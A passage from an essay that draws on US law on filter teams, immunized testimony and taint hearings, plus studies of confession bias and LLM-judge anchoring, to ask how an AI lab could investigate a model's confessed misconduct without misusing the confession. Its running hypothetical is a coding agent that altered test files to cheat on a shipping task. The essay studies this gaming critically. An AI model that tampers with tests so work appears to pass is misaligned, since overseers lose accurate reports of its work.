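Trial courts have set similar limits. Steptoe's *DOJ Taint Team Practice Affirmed but Protocols Questioned* discusses two rulings, one from an earlier stage of the Miami case. In both, the court accepted filter teams in principle but found that privilege holders had too little protection if documents went to prosecutors without the holders' review. In 2021, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia relied on the Eleventh Circuit's decision but still found the government's proposed protocol insufficient and an injunction justified (*In the Matter of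 the Search of Information Associated with Redacted*).

### When a court does the sorting

On 14 January 2026, FBI agents searched the home of Hannah Natanson, a *Washington Post* reporter, and took two laptops, a phone, a portable drive, a recording device and a fitness watch. They were investigating Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a government contractor whom they suspected of giving her classified information. The government did not claim probable cause to believe that Natanson had committed a crime. The devices probably contained a few documents about Perez-Lugones and more than a thousand unrelated ones, including notes, drafts and messages from confidential sources, of whom she had more than 1,200 in the federal government.

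The *Post* objected on the day of the search, and the court soon ordered the government not to review anything without permission. The government proposed a filter team that would set aside material that was privileged, otherwise protected or outside the warrant, and send the rest to the prosecutors.

On 24 February, Magistrate Judge Porter refused and said that the court would review the devices itself. He did not return everything to Natanson, because the government had a strong interest in prosecuting leaks and protecting classified information. But he had lost confidence in what the government told the court. Its warrant application had not mentioned the Privacy Protection Act, a 1980 law that restricts searches for journalists' material.

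On 4 May, Judge Trenga of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia upheld the decision in *Search of the Real Property and Premises of Hannah Natanson* (2026). He relied heavily on the Baltimore ruling because in both cases the government had seized a large amount of protected material to get a few relevant documents. Natanson's files included exchanges with her lawyers, but he based the decision mainly on the Privacy Protection Act and the First Amendment's protection of the press. In his view, the Act barred the government from searching the protected material it had seized. A filter team could not solve that problem because its members work for the government.

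The government objected that a judge who searches devices is doing police work, and that he might not recognise classified information. For example, Natanson might have emailed her editor a few lines from an unnamed source, and only a specialist could tell they were secret. Trenga answered that Porter had taken no part in the seizure and could ask the government, Natanson and the *Post* for help. Porter had already ordered the government to propose search terms, some of which it could give him confidentially.

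Department of Justice regulations require filter teams, among other safeguards, when agents search a journalist's records. Trenga did not say filter teams would never be enough. He accepted that the government might be able to search such material in other circumstances, but he had found no earlier case with a comparable seizure.

### The argument over in-house teams

The government's best argument for filter teams is speed. Within about five weeks of the Baltimore search, the filter team had substantially reviewed all the seized material. In the Miami case, the trial judge worried that routinely reviewing lawfully seized documents would be too burdensome for judges or special masters. A privilege holder who reviews the documents first may also stall, and prosecutors in that case warned that their investigation would halt. King was less sympathetic about delay, reasoning that the Baltimore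 prosecutors had chosen to search a law firm and use a filter team, and should have expected a legal challenge.

Another argument for filter teams is secrecy, because a suspect who sees the search terms or the requested documents may work out what the investigators suspect. In Winget's case, the government relied on the rule that grand juries work in secret. Boggs thought the extra risk was minimal, since Winget's lawyers would see only documents that mentioned lawyers or others on his list. The government also argued that it had its own reason to be careful, since a leak from the filter team could lead to a hearing on whether its evidence was tainted.

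Finally, the government can point out that courts have widely accepted filter teams. The Eleventh Circuit listed eight other appeals courts, including the Fourth Circuit, that had in some cases approved of the teams or at least declined to criticise them. According to *Who Should Guard the Attorney-client Privilege When Documents Are Seized*, courts have approved them for 30 years. The search of Donald Trump's home at Mar-a-Lago was extraordinary, but Fox and colleagues call its court-approved filter team routine. Some of this acceptance may reflect a lack of scrutiny. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2022) writes that until recently courts took no active part in policing the teams.

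Critics reply that the conflict of interest remains no matter how well the team behaves. Podgor and Metcalf add that the choice between a filter team and a special master has been inconsistent in prominent cases, including those of Cohen, Rudy Giuliani and Michael Avenatti. Dincher (2023) is more favourable in *How to Fix DOJ Privilege Teams*, where she calls the process great in theory and wants to repair it.

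Another failure occurred in the prosecution of James Comey, the former FBI director. In November 2025, a magistrate judge found that an agent who had been exposed to possibly privileged messages later testified before the grand jury that was deciding whether to charge Comey. A different judge dismissed the indictment later that month, ruling that the prosecutor who obtained it had been unlawfully appointed, so the dismissal doesn't show what a court would have done about the agent's testimony.

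These opinions show that filter teams sometimes fail badly, but none gives a failure rate. The rate can't be worked out from the cases either, because a leak that nobody notices never reaches a court. Where only the filter team sees the released documents before prosecutors do, the privilege holder can't help count the mistakes.

### Who employs the team, and who can object

These rulings raise two questions about any filter team: who employs it, and who can object before it releases anything.

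Whether it matters who employs the filter team depends on what the protection is for. Government employees can do the filtering if the aim is to stop prosecutors from using a document, provided they are far enough from the case, as in the Miami protocol. But no government team can do it if the government must not read the document at all, which is why Natanson's files went to a judge. OpenAI's promise about confessions limits how it uses them in training but does not stop its staff from reading them. A team of the lab's own employees could in principle keep such a promise, though an outside custodian would be more convincing to anyone who doubted the lab.

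Privilege holders need to be able to object before files are released, because later remedies are weak. The Eleventh Circuit noted that a court can exclude privileged evidence from a trial, but this doesn't help people who are never charged, and it can't restore the privacy of those who are. In the Miami case, the companies had lawyers, copies of the files and 45 days to review each batch. A model that reports its own misbehaviour has none of these, so a lab that wanted a similar check would have to appoint someone to object on the model's behalf.

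## What must investigators prove once a protected statement exists?

In privilege cases, the holder's best protection is a chance to object before anyone releases a document. A witness compelled to testify under immunity has no such chance, because the government will hear the testimony. American law protects the witness afterwards by making prosecutors prove where the rest of their evidence came from. A model that confesses is in a similar position, so its protection depends on what the lab can later show about where the lab's other evidence came from.

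### The burden of proof

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution gives witnesses the right to refuse to give incriminating answers. Older federal statutes overcame this right by granting transactional immunity, which ruled out any prosecution for the offence the witness had testified about. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court upheld, with two justices dissenting, a statute that only bars prosecutors from using the testimony or evidence derived from it.

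Since an immunized witness could now stand trial, courts needed a way to keep the testimony from contributing to the case. The Supreme Court took its rule from *Murphy v. Waterfront Commission* (1964), a decision about federal prosecution of people who had testified under a state's grant of immunity. The defendant has to show only that they gave immunized testimony on matters related to the case. The prosecutors must then show an independent, legitimate source for the disputed evidence. In a passage of *Kastigar* that the Department of Justice reproduces, the Court added that this burden "is not limited to a negation of taint". Prosecutors therefore can't meet it just by swearing, however honestly, that nobody used the statement.

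The aim is to leave the witness and the government roughly where they would have been if the witness had refused to answer. The government gains nothing from the testimony, but it keeps whatever evidence it already had or would have found anyway.

A judge examines the evidence at a Kastigar hearing, usually before the trial. Prosecutors need to show only that their evidence is more likely than not independent of the protected statement, but courts call the burden heavy because it applies to all the evidence prosecutors want to use. *United States of America v. Paul A. Slough et al*, a 2009 opinion by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in the prosecution of five Blackwater security guards, describes two ways to meet it. The government can show that a witness was never exposed to the protected statement, or that investigators recorded ("canned") the witness's account before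 any exposure. If tainted evidence was used, prosecutors can save the case by proving beyond reasonable doubt that it made no difference. Otherwise, a convicted defendant gets a new trial, and if the tainted evidence went to the grand jury, the court must dismiss the indictment.

By this standard, to use the second altered file in the shipping example, a lab would need something like a dated report from an automatic check that had listed the file.

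### Answers under threat of dismissal

The law sometimes imposes immunity that nobody has granted. In *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967), police officers had to answer questions or lose their jobs. The Supreme Court held that this was not a free choice and that prosecutors could not use the answers. Every federal appeals court to consider the question has since held that such statements are also protected against derivative use. The protection applies only if the employee reasonably believed that they would lose their job for refusing to answer.

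A lab's situation is closer to *Garrity* than to grand jury testimony, because the employer who demands the statement may have legitimate uses for it. The Blackwater guards worked in Iraq under a State Department contract, and after any shooting they had to fill in a form describing what they had done. The form included a warning that they could be dismissed for refusing and a promise that nobody would use the statement, or evidence gained from it, against them in a criminal case. The promise did not cover lies or mention discipline, although the form described the inquiry as one into possible misconduct.

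A lab could draw a similar line, using a confession to repair its training while promising not to base certain other decisions on it.

### The official precautions

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Steps to Avoid Taint*, an archived page of guidance for prosecutors, lists three precautions to take when the government may later prosecute an immunized witness:

1. Before the witness testifies, put a signed and dated memorandum in the file summarising the existing evidence against the witness, with its dates and sources.
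2. Record the testimony word for word and keep it in a secure place, with a record of who has access.
3. After the testimony, keep a record of the date and source of any new evidence about the witness.

None of the steps calls for separate staff. A different manual, on criminal civil rights cases, advises prosecutors to have people outside their team review and redact statements that *Garrity* might protect. The trial judge quoted that manual in the Blackwater case.

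A filter team reduces the chance that an investigator reads the statement. The memorandum is useful even if the investigator does read it, because it proves what the government already knew. But it can't help with evidence that nobody had yet found, which is why the third step matters. For an AI lab, the log is a natural equivalent of the memorandum because most of it exists before the model confesses, but the lab must be able to prove that nobody changed it afterwards.

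### Clean prosecutors, exposed witnesses

The Iran-Contra prosecutions show why a wall around the investigators may not be enough. In 1987, congressional committees investigated how Reagan administration officials had secretly sold weapons to Iran and sent some of the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. The committees gave immunity to Oliver North, a former White House aide, and John Poindexter, a former national security adviser, who then testified on television. Meanwhile, Lawrence Walsh, an independent counsel (a prosecutor from outside the Justice Department), was building criminal cases against both men.

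Greene (1989), in *United States v. Poindexter*, describes how Walsh tried to keep the testimony out of those cases. His lawyers avoided news coverage of the affair, and his staff cut references to Poindexter's testimony from news reports. The grand jurors were repeatedly told not to follow the hearings, and each witness was told not to repeat immunized testimony. Prosecutors knew of much of the grand jury's evidence, and virtually all the important witnesses, before Congress granted any immunity.

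Two prosecutors who joined after the hearings had not had this protection during them. Greene, the trial judge, had them testify about what they remembered. One had read part of a magazine article speculating about a document that showed the president had approved the transfer of money to the rebels. Greene considered this too remote to disqualify him. Poindexter wanted the government to prove that his testimony had not influenced anyone, even unconsciously. Greene refused to require this and asked instead whether the precautions worked "as a practical matter".

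The trial witnesses were harder to shield from the televised testimony, because many had taken part in the events and followed the hearings about them. In *United States v. North* (1990), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, found no significant exposure among the prosecutors but faulted the trial court for not examining how the testimony had affected the witnesses.

*United States of America v. Paul Alvin Slough, et al* (Williams, 2011) recounts the example of Robert McFarlane, another former national security adviser, who had asked the congressional committees for a second hearing so that he could respond to North's testimony. McFarlane later testified at North's trial, and the trial court had not determined what use, if any, he had made of what North said. Under the *North* decision, compelled testimony may not shape a witness's evidence, no matter who exposed the witness to it.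 The trial court had to go through the evidence witness by witness, and line by line where necessary.

The D.C. Circuit reversed Poindexter's conviction in 1991, partly because of similar concerns about witnesses. Greene's confidence in the precautions had been too optimistic.

In a lab, the equivalent witnesses include engineers who explain logs and monitors that flag suspicious steps. Even if the investigators have never seen the confession, it can shape their findings when they rely on an engineer who has. Asking the engineer to stick to the log may help, but Walsh's witnesses had received similar instructions.

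### The taint attorney whom prosecutors ignored

In the Blackwater case, the prosecutors themselves breached the wall between them and the protected statements. On 16 September 2007, Blackwater guards opened fire in Nisur Square in Baghdad, allegedly killing 14 people and wounding 20. Prosecutors said the victims were unarmed civilians, while the guards said insurgents had attacked them.

State Department agents interviewed the guards within hours, and two days later the guards gave written statements on the form that promised immunity. ABC News soon obtained and quoted from the written statements, and other news organisations followed.

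The Justice Department recognised the problem early. State Department officials had briefed some of its lawyers and the FBI on findings that drew on the guards' statements. The Justice Department replaced those who had attended the briefings with prosecutors and investigators who had not. It also appointed Raymond Hulser, an experienced prosecutor, as taint attorney to screen material from the State Department, Blackwater and the press before the trial team saw it. Hulser helped write a protocol to keep FBI agents in Baghdad away from the guards' statements.

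Hulser treated the first interviews as compelled, even though the agents had not used the form that day. All five defendants had given statements after earlier shootings, so they could reasonably have believed they had to answer. He also warned the team against interviewing the State Department agents. He called the agent in charge "thoroughly tainted" because the guards' answers might have affected what the agent looked for, when he looked for it, and what he wrote in his reports.

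At first, this advice reached the trial team through another official. Kenneth Kohl, the lead prosecutor, replied "Got it" to one forwarded email and later testified that he hadn't read it. In January and February 2008, his team interviewed all the State Department agents who had questioned the guards on the day of the shooting, and asked them what the guards had said.

The prosecutors then cited those first interviews to get a warrant for the guards' email accounts, where they hoped to find drafts of the written statements. An FBI agent found drafts by two of the defendants, read them and put them in a binder for the prosecution team. Nobody had told Hulser about the warrant. Kohl testified that he reprimanded the agent for reading the drafts, though the agent described the search as Kohl's project.

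In April, Kohl and Hulser met to settle their disagreement and agreed that Kohl alone would decide which newly requested material could go straight to his team and which needed screening. This defeated much of the purpose of having a taint attorney, because the person Hulser was supposed to protect now controlled what Hulser saw. Hulser later testified that he had told Kohl at the meeting to make no use of the first interviews, while Kohl testified that Hulser had not expressly forbidden it. In August, Kohl asked for the State Department's reports of those interviews and read them.

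Exposed witnesses were a problem here too. Three important prosecution witnesses were members of the guards' convoy. Two admitted reading defendants' leaked statements, and the third said he might have read some of the convoy's statements. The prosecutors told them to testify only about what they had seen and heard, but later concluded that protected material might have reached the grand jury anyway. They started again with a second grand jury, using edited transcripts and an FBI agent who was new to the case.

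The trial judge found that the edits had gone beyond removing protected material. For example, the prosecutors cut one witness's testimony that he never saw a particular defendant fire and that the man certainly wasn't shooting wildly, even though it had nothing to do with the compelled statements. Filtering evidence can therefore distort a case as well as protect it, so a lab would need someone to check what its filter team cuts from a log.

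Kohl had also told the second grand jury that the defendants had made statements under a promise of immunity. The government said he was trying to find out whether any jurors had read them. The judge did not believe this, and thought Kohl might have wanted the jurors to know that the government was withholding incriminating statements. An investigator in a lab could similarly be influenced by knowing that a confession existed, even without knowing what it contained.

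The Kastigar hearing lasted three weeks and included 25 witnesses. The judge concluded that the government had used compelled statements to find leads, choose whom to charge and obtain the indictment. He found many of the prosecutors' and investigators' explanations contradictory or unbelievable, and dismissed the charges against all five guards.

### What the appeals court changed

In April 2011, the D.C. Circuit overturned the dismissal for four of the guards. The fifth, Nicholas Slatten, was no longer in the appeal because the government had asked to drop his indictment while keeping the option of charging him again. Writing for the court, Williams objected to how the trial judge had decided which evidence the compelled statements had tainted. He did not challenge the account of Hulser's ignored warnings.

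The judge had excluded witnesses' entire testimony when only parts of it might have been tainted. For example, two members of the convoy remembered details that appeared neither in the defendants' statements nor in the news reports based on them. They could not have learned those details from the statements, though reading the statements might still have prompted a witness to come forward. The trial court had to separate the affected parts of the testimony from the rest.

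It also had to consider other sources for the same information. News reports that insurgents had attacked the convoy relied partly on accounts from all 19 convoy members, and Blackwater representatives had also said this. A witness who answered that claim might therefore have been responding to someone other than the defendants. Physical evidence could also have an independent source, since bullet marks on vehicles, for example, would lead any competent investigator to look for shell casings.

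When a compelled statement and an independent source might both have led to a piece of evidence, Williams asked whether the government would have obtained it without the statement. One convoy member had written a journal after reading news reports based partly on the defendants' statements. The trial judge had excluded the journal because those reports were "a cause" of it. Under Williams's test, the government could use the journal by showing that the convoy member would more likely than not have written it without the statements.

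Williams also required a separate assessment for each defendant, because evidence tainted against one guard might still be valid against another. The case went back to the trial court for this more detailed analysis.

His approach would be useful for a lab because one careless disclosure would not ruin an entire investigation. If an investigator reads the shipping agent's confession and then finds a third altered file that the confession never mentioned, the finding may still be independent, unless the confession caused the investigator to search more widely. The lab might settle this by showing that its routine check covered all the files. A lab can sometimes run the check to find out what would have happened without the protected statement, which a court often has to guess.

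### An audit that came first

The government met its burden in the prosecution of William Kilroy, an insurance broker. In August 1985, he told FBI agents in Las Vegas that he had embezzled pension money from the National Council of Senior Citizens, a Washington non-profit. Later that month, he made a plea agreement in a different fraud case, and the government promised him use immunity for what he had already said. In 1990, a grand jury indicted him for the embezzlement.

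Sentelle (1994), in *United States of America v. William J. Kilroy*, held that the prosecution could go ahead. The strongest evidence of independence from Kilroy's confession came from an outside accountant. Before Kilroy confessed, the organisation's controller had asked the accountant to audit the pension plan. In June 1985, the accountant reported that he had reason to believe Kilroy had stolen from it. By late September, still unaware of the confession, he had worked out that $573,000 was missing.

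The Washington prosecutor learned that Kilroy had confessed, but he told the Labor Department's first investigator, James Pitt, to rely on sources independent of the Las Vegas case. When Robert Wagner opened a criminal investigation in late 1986, the prosecutor told him not to seek information from the FBI offices in Las Vegas or Baltimore. He also told Wagner to warn the people he interviewed not to pass on anything from the immunized statements.

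Wagner was the only witness before the grand jury, and the trial judge found that he had not been exposed to the immunized information before he testified. The appeals court accepted this finding and therefore saw no need for the line-by-line review that *North* had required.

The separation was far from perfect. Pitt had asked an FBI agent in Las Vegas for Kilroy's records. The agent refused but confirmed the confession and warned that it was immunized. Pitt later obtained records of the statements from the FBI's Baltimore office, though he apparently kept them out of the file that Wagner used.

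Judge Silberman dissented because he thought the government had left too many gaps in its proof. Pitt had admitted giving Wagner "a summary of some of the stuff I looked at" and could remember only one specific detail. The government had also not explained why Pitt opened an investigation. At his first meeting with the accountant, Pitt had received a copy of Kilroy's Las Vegas indictment, which the parties treated as a product of the immunized statements, and he called the prosecutor that afternoon.

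Silberman suggested that a standard procedure might have helped, such as always investigating complaints that involved more than a certain amount of money, but the government offered no evidence of one. A lab could easily adopt a rule of investigating every coding job in which an agent changed a test's expected output.

The judges also disagreed about the audit. Kilroy argued that the controller might have ordered it after reading a newspaper report of the Las Vegas indictment. The controller had died, and nobody knew whether he had seen the article. Wagner had testified that the pension plan had grown large enough for regulations to require an audit, which gave the majority another explanation for it. The majority added that even if the article had made the controller suspicious, this would not count as use of Kilroy's statements. Silberman thought it would, and that the government should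 bear the risk of any gap in the evidence.

The decision is also relevant to how a lab words its promises. Kilroy's agreement included a promise of "use immunity" but did not mention derivative use. The court held that, unless an agreement indicates otherwise, people in criminal justice generally understand the phrase to cover derivative use as well. A lab that promised a model "use immunity", intending only to keep the confession itself out of its decisions, could be taken to have also promised not to use evidence derived from the confession.

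### New interviewers, same prisoner

At Guantánamo Bay, the US government tried to get around earlier coercion by using new interviewers. The CIA had held several terrorism suspects in secret prisons and abused them during interrogation. After the suspects were moved to Guantánamo in 2006, FBI agents questioned them again. Prosecutors wanted to use the new statements at trial and described them as "clean" of the CIA's coercion. The interviewers became known as clean teams.

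The approach has failed in every ruling so far. According to Lawdragon's *Sept. 11 Judge Suppresses Final FBI Confession* (2026), military judges have excluded the confessions of five prisoners. The first was Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri, whom the government accuses of planning the 2000 attack on the warship USS *Cole*. A judge excluded his statements in 2023, and the Court of Military Commission Review upheld the decision. In April 2025, Judge McCall excluded the statements of Ammar al-Baluchi, one of the defendants in the September 11 case, finding that the CIA had tortured him. The government's appeal is pending.

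McCall's successor, Judge Schrama, excluded the statements of the other three current defendants between August and October 2026, after considering whether they had spoken voluntarily to the FBI. According to the Military Commissions Trial Judiciary's *United States of America v. Khalid Shaikh Mohammad* (2026), the prosecution had to prove that Mohammad's statements to the FBI were voluntary and not tainted by what the CIA had done to him.

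The agents had told the prisoners they did not have to take part. Frank Pellegrino, who interviewed Mohammad, told CBS News (*Judge throws out confession by alleged 9/11 mastermind Khalid Sheikh Mohammed*, 2026) that he could not have made this clearer and that he believed the confession was voluntary. But the agents had not given the usual warnings about the rights to silence and a lawyer, or told the prisoners that their statements to the CIA could not be used against them.

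The setting also undermined the fresh start. The interviews with Mohammad took place about four months after he left CIA custody, in a part of Guantánamo that had been a secret CIA prison. Lawdragon's *Judge Cites Extraordinary Abuse in Suppressing Alleged 9/11 Mastermind's Confession* (2026) reports that Schrama found no "genuine break" from the earlier treatment. For Walid bin Attash, Schrama noted that the FBI had asked about subjects the prisoner had previously discussed under coercion. He also excluded bin Attash's statements from further interviews in October 2007 and February 2008.

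It would not have been enough for the FBI agents to avoid reading the CIA's reports, because the prisoners remembered their interrogations and could repeat the same answers to an interviewer who knew nothing about those sessions. Mohammad's lawyers had separately reserved the argument that his FBI statements derived from his earlier ones, but the ruling on voluntariness did not depend on that argument.

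Asking a coding agent for a report is nothing like this abuse, but a lab could make a similar mistake about independence. Suppose an investigator who has not seen the agent's confession questions the same running copy of the model while the confession is still in its conversation history. The model can read its earlier answer and repeat it, so the second answer is not independent evidence. To avoid this, the lab would have to start from a point before the confession, and even then the lab's promise might cover the new answer.

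The government still has other evidence in the September 11 case, including intercepted calls and secret recordings from Guantánamo, though the defence will try to exclude much of that too. Prosecutors decided not to appeal the Mohammad ruling, to avoid delaying a trial set for June 2028.

### Use in the prosecutor's mind

Some uses of a protected statement produce no new evidence. A prosecutor who has read it may refuse a plea bargain, interpret a document differently, plan better questions for a witness or become more determined to bring charges. Courts call this non-evidentiary use and disagree about whether *Kastigar* forbids it.

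The Eighth Circuit took an especially strict view in *United States v. McDaniel* (1973). As Adams (1980) explains in *United States of America v. Albert C. Pantone*, a US attorney had read 472 pages of McDaniel's immunized testimony before McDaniel was indicted. The testimony covered the same transactions as the charges. The US attorney did not know that McDaniel had immunity, so he had no reason to keep what he read separate from his other information. The court thought it virtually impossible for the government to prove that the US attorney had not used the testimony.

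Other courts worried that this rule would give a defendant complete immunity whenever a prosecutor read the testimony. In *Pantone*, the Third Circuit allowed the same US attorney to question a defendant under immunity and then prosecute him. Pantone, a former Pittsburgh magistrate, had been convicted of taking part in a bail-bond bribery scheme, but an appeals court ordered a new trial. Before that trial, the US attorney questioned him in front of a grand jury about a similar arrangement with a different man.

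The court could check for mental use by comparing the US attorney's evidence, questions and strategy with the transcript of the first trial, since he had promised to present the same case again. He also gave the defence a copy of the immunized testimony, and the court found no sign that he had learned anything new from it. Adams accepted that the testimony might have made the US attorney more confident, but did not think this mattered under the Constitution when he had already won a conviction.

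Adams found that the government had met its burden even under *McDaniel*'s broad definition of use, and he did not decide that mental use is generally allowed. His reasoning depends on a complete record of how the prosecutor handled the case before hearing the testimony. A lab could create a similar record by having its investigators write down their findings before they see a confession, but the comparison would be much less useful if they had not yet examined the important evidence.

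In the Eleventh Circuit case *U.S. v. Byrd* (1985), Thomas Byrd, a Georgia state employee, testified under immunity before a grand jury. The same grand jury indicted him, so a court dismissed the charges. The government then went to a second grand jury with a new prosecutor who had not seen the testimony. However, that grand jury's only evidence came from an FBI agent who had read Byrd's testimony and who summarised other people's accounts.

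A magistrate judge compared the material and found that the government had known all the evidence by mid-June 1983, when Byrd testified. The trial judge still dismissed the new indictment because reading Byrd's testimony might have influenced the agent's summary, even if the agent denied it in good faith. The Eleventh Circuit reversed, holding that the trial court had misapplied *Kastigar*. Besides the agent's denial, the government had submitted its earlier evidence and a transcript of his grand jury testimony for the court to inspect.

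In the Blackwater appeal, Williams had to decide whether prosecutors could use compelled statements when choosing whom to indict, a question *North* had left open. He sided with the courts that allow it, at least for the decision to bring charges, because he did not want judges to supervise prosecutors' internal decisions or work out what had caused each one. The Eleventh Circuit had warned in *Byrd* that a ban would turn use immunity into complete immunity. Williams thought this slightly exaggerated, since prosecutors could build a firewall and have people who had not been exposed to the statements make the decision, though this would take more staff.

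The stricter view still has some support. In *United States v. Hsia* (2001), where the government had made no effort to keep the prosecutors away from the testimony, a trial judge in Washington held that *Kastigar* prohibits mental use. Ten years later, Williams rejected that prohibition for decisions to indict, but he left some other kinds of mental use undecided.

A lab would have good reason to take the stricter view even if most courts don't. The reluctance in Williams to examine prosecutors' decisions doesn't apply to a company reviewing its own staff, and it is little guide to whether a protected statement distorts their judgement. That judgement matters because most of the work of deciding whether an agent altered a test to cheat or to correct a mistake is interpreting the evidence.

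## Does reading a confession change how people and models judge other evidence?

Courts disagree about how far a prosecutor may use a protected statement in his own thinking, partly because nobody can observe that thinking. Psychologists can test how a confession affects judgment by showing it to some people and not to others, asking everyone to judge the same evidence, and comparing the answers. Computer scientists have begun to run similar experiments on language models, which are better subjects in one respect, because a lab can always run another copy of the same model that has never seen the confession.

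### Witnesses and handwriting

In a 2009 experiment, the psychologists Lisa Hasel and Saul Kassin staged a theft in front of volunteers, then asked them to pick the thief out of a line-up that did not include him. Two days later, they told the volunteers that someone in the line-up had confessed. Of the volunteers who had picked someone else, 61% changed their choice. Of those who had correctly picked nobody, 50% identified the confessor once they knew which man he was.

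ASIS's *Confessions Corrupting Witnesses* (2009), a security trade press article, quotes Hasel's view that a confession and an eyewitness "really should just be considered one piece of evidence", because without the confession there would have been no eyewitness. A jury that heard about both would probably treat them as two strong pieces of evidence.

A confession can also change how people compare handwriting, which is harder to explain than a witness with a two-day-old memory deferring to someone who says he did it. In 2014, Jeff Kukucka and Kassin gave people a summary of a criminal case and asked them to compare the culprit's handwriting with the defendant's. People whose summary mentioned a confession were more likely to conclude, wrongly, that the same person had written both. The confession had the same effect in a second experiment, where people rated the samples before and after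 reading the summary. A jailhouse informant's report of a confession can also influence how people judge handwriting, if the informant seems reliable.

Most of these volunteers were not trained examiners. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) argue that professionals have the same problem, and call it forensic confirmation bias. One of their examples is Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer whose fingerprints FBI examiners wrongly matched to a print from the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Mayfield had not confessed, so his case is evidence about the influence of context in general.

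To study real confessions, Kassin and two other colleagues went through the Innocence Project's files on prisoners cleared by DNA tests. They found that cases with a false confession were more likely to contain several kinds of faulty evidence than cases with a mistaken eyewitness. The most common additional error was bad forensic science, and in cases with several errors the confession tended to come first. We would expect that order if confessions corrupt other evidence. But detectives already certain of a suspect's guilt may have pressed both the suspect and the crime laboratory, so we can't tell from the files whether the confessions caused the other errors.

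An engineer deciding whether the shipping agent's edit was a fraud or a correction is in roughly the position of the people comparing handwriting.

### Judges who tried to ignore what they knew

Judges regularly have to set aside inadmissible evidence, as trained investigators would have to set aside a confession they had read. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski's *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005) tested whether judges can do this. The researchers gave short written cases to judges at five judicial conferences. For each case, some judges received only the admissible facts, while others also received information they were legally required to disregard.

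One case closely resembles a promise to a model. Sam Kaiser, convicted of possessing methamphetamine, agreed to cooperate with prosecutors, who promised not to use anything he told them against him. His sentence had to be between 78 and 97 months. Thirteen judges learned only that he had named his supplier. Twelve of them gave him the minimum, and the researchers excluded the other, who went below the permitted range. The remaining 15 judges also learned that Kaiser had helped his cousin make the drug and that the cousin's 15-year-old girlfriend often tried it for them. Kaiser had revealed this to the prosecutors, who broke their promise by using it to ask for a longer sentence.

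Thirteen of the 15 judges refused, enforcing the promise. Yet these 13 gave Kaiser an average hypothetical sentence of 85.9 months, almost eight extra months, and only six of them chose the minimum. The groups were very small, though the difference was statistically significant.

In another case, which involved a privileged recording, a consultant claimed that a film studio had promised him a producer's credit. Of the judges who knew nothing about the recording, 25 out of 45 (55.6%) found for him. The others read an excerpt in which he told his lawyer that he had been too nervous to ask for the credit. Of these, 7 out of 24 (29.2%) who excluded the recording as privileged found for him, as did 3 out of 12 (25%) who admitted it. Excluding the recording therefore made no detectable difference once a judge had read the excerpt, though the numbers are small. One judge added a "recuse self" box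 to the questionnaire and ticked it.

The judges were better at disregarding an actual confession. They read about a man in a ski mask who had robbed a shop of $200. The evidence against the suspect was thin: a similar car, a cashier who thought he recognised the voice, some cash, gloves and shopping bags. Some judges also read that the suspect had asked twice for a lawyer, that the police had kept questioning him, and that he had then confessed, giving details that matched the crime. All but one of these judges excluded the confession. Of the judges who excluded it, 20.7% convicted him, compared with 17.7% of those who had never heard of it. The difference was not significant.

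This result counts against the idea that nobody can disregard a confession, but it has limits. Wistrich and colleagues had a 93% chance of detecting a 30-point difference and only about a 26% chance of detecting a 10-point one (the article swaps its figures for 10 and 20 points). They also asked the judges only for a verdict, not for their opinion of the voice identification or the car. They suggest that the judges may have known the confession was influencing them and compensated by demanding more certainty before convicting. If so, the confession did change how the judges saw the other evidence, and they corrected for it when they reached a verdict.

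A lab can't rely on that kind of correction. Its investigators make many small judgements before anyone reaches a decision, such as which files to open, whether a line of code looks careless, and which alerts to follow up. Being stricter about the final finding doesn't correct those earlier judgements. Wistrich and colleagues also warn that judges may be unable to tell which information they can safely ignore, so an investigator's assurance that a confession had no effect is weak evidence, even if it is sincere.

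### Writing the judgement down first

Telling people to disregard evidence helps a little. A meta-analysis of 48 studies, with 8,474 participants, found that inadmissible evidence still affects verdicts when a judge tells jurors to ignore it. Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* quotes a description of the remaining effect as small but robust. When the evidence favoured the prosecution, the instruction worked less well if the judge gave no reason for it or said that the police had obtained the evidence illegally. Jurors may resent being told what not to think about. A lab that has to ask an exposed investigator to disregard a confession should therefore explain that it made a promise, though none of these studies tested that reason.

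Forensic scientists have a better procedure, called linear sequential unmasking, for evidence that an examiner will eventually need to see in context. The examiner first studies only the material from the crime scene, for example by marking the features of a smudged fingerprint, and writes down what they see before looking at the suspect's print. After that, they look at whatever background the work requires. They may change their mind, but they have to log each change and the reason for it.

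In the shipping case, the investigator would first get the two versions of the test file, the user's instructions and the function that calculates the charge. Suppose they write that they are 60% confident the edit was deliberate cheating. If they then read the confession and raise this to 95%, the record would show how much the confession changed their confidence. A lab that had promised not to use the confession could go back to the 60% estimate.

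The record protects only the judgements the investigator made before reading the confession. It does not help recover evidence the investigator never looked for, or stopped looking for because the confession seemed to settle the matter.

Wistrich and colleagues recommend something closer to a filter team. They would assign two judges to each case, one to decide the merits and the other to handle settlement talks, disputes over evidence and everything else. The two could swap roles in the next case. The drawback is that both judges have to learn the case.

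### Language models with a verdict in front of them

Models are also influenced by verdicts they have been told to treat as background. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight language models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with a score of 4 or more meaning acceptance. The texts were five each of summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers.

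Each model marked each answer under three conditions. In the first, it received only the task, the answer and the marking guide. In the second, it also received a note that the answer was a revision. In the third, the note included an attempt number and a previous score, which the researchers drew at random from below the pass mark. The researchers didn't tell the models that the score was random and unrelated to the answer's quality. An independent judge should have given the same marks in all three conditions.

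Seven of the eight models gave lower marks when they saw the previous score. The effect ranged from tiny to large:

| Model | Change in average score | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The changes in acceptance for the two Llama models could be due to chance, as could the change in score for Llama-3.1-8B. All of these are older models, and their results differ too much to predict how a current monitor would behave, so a lab would have to test its own.

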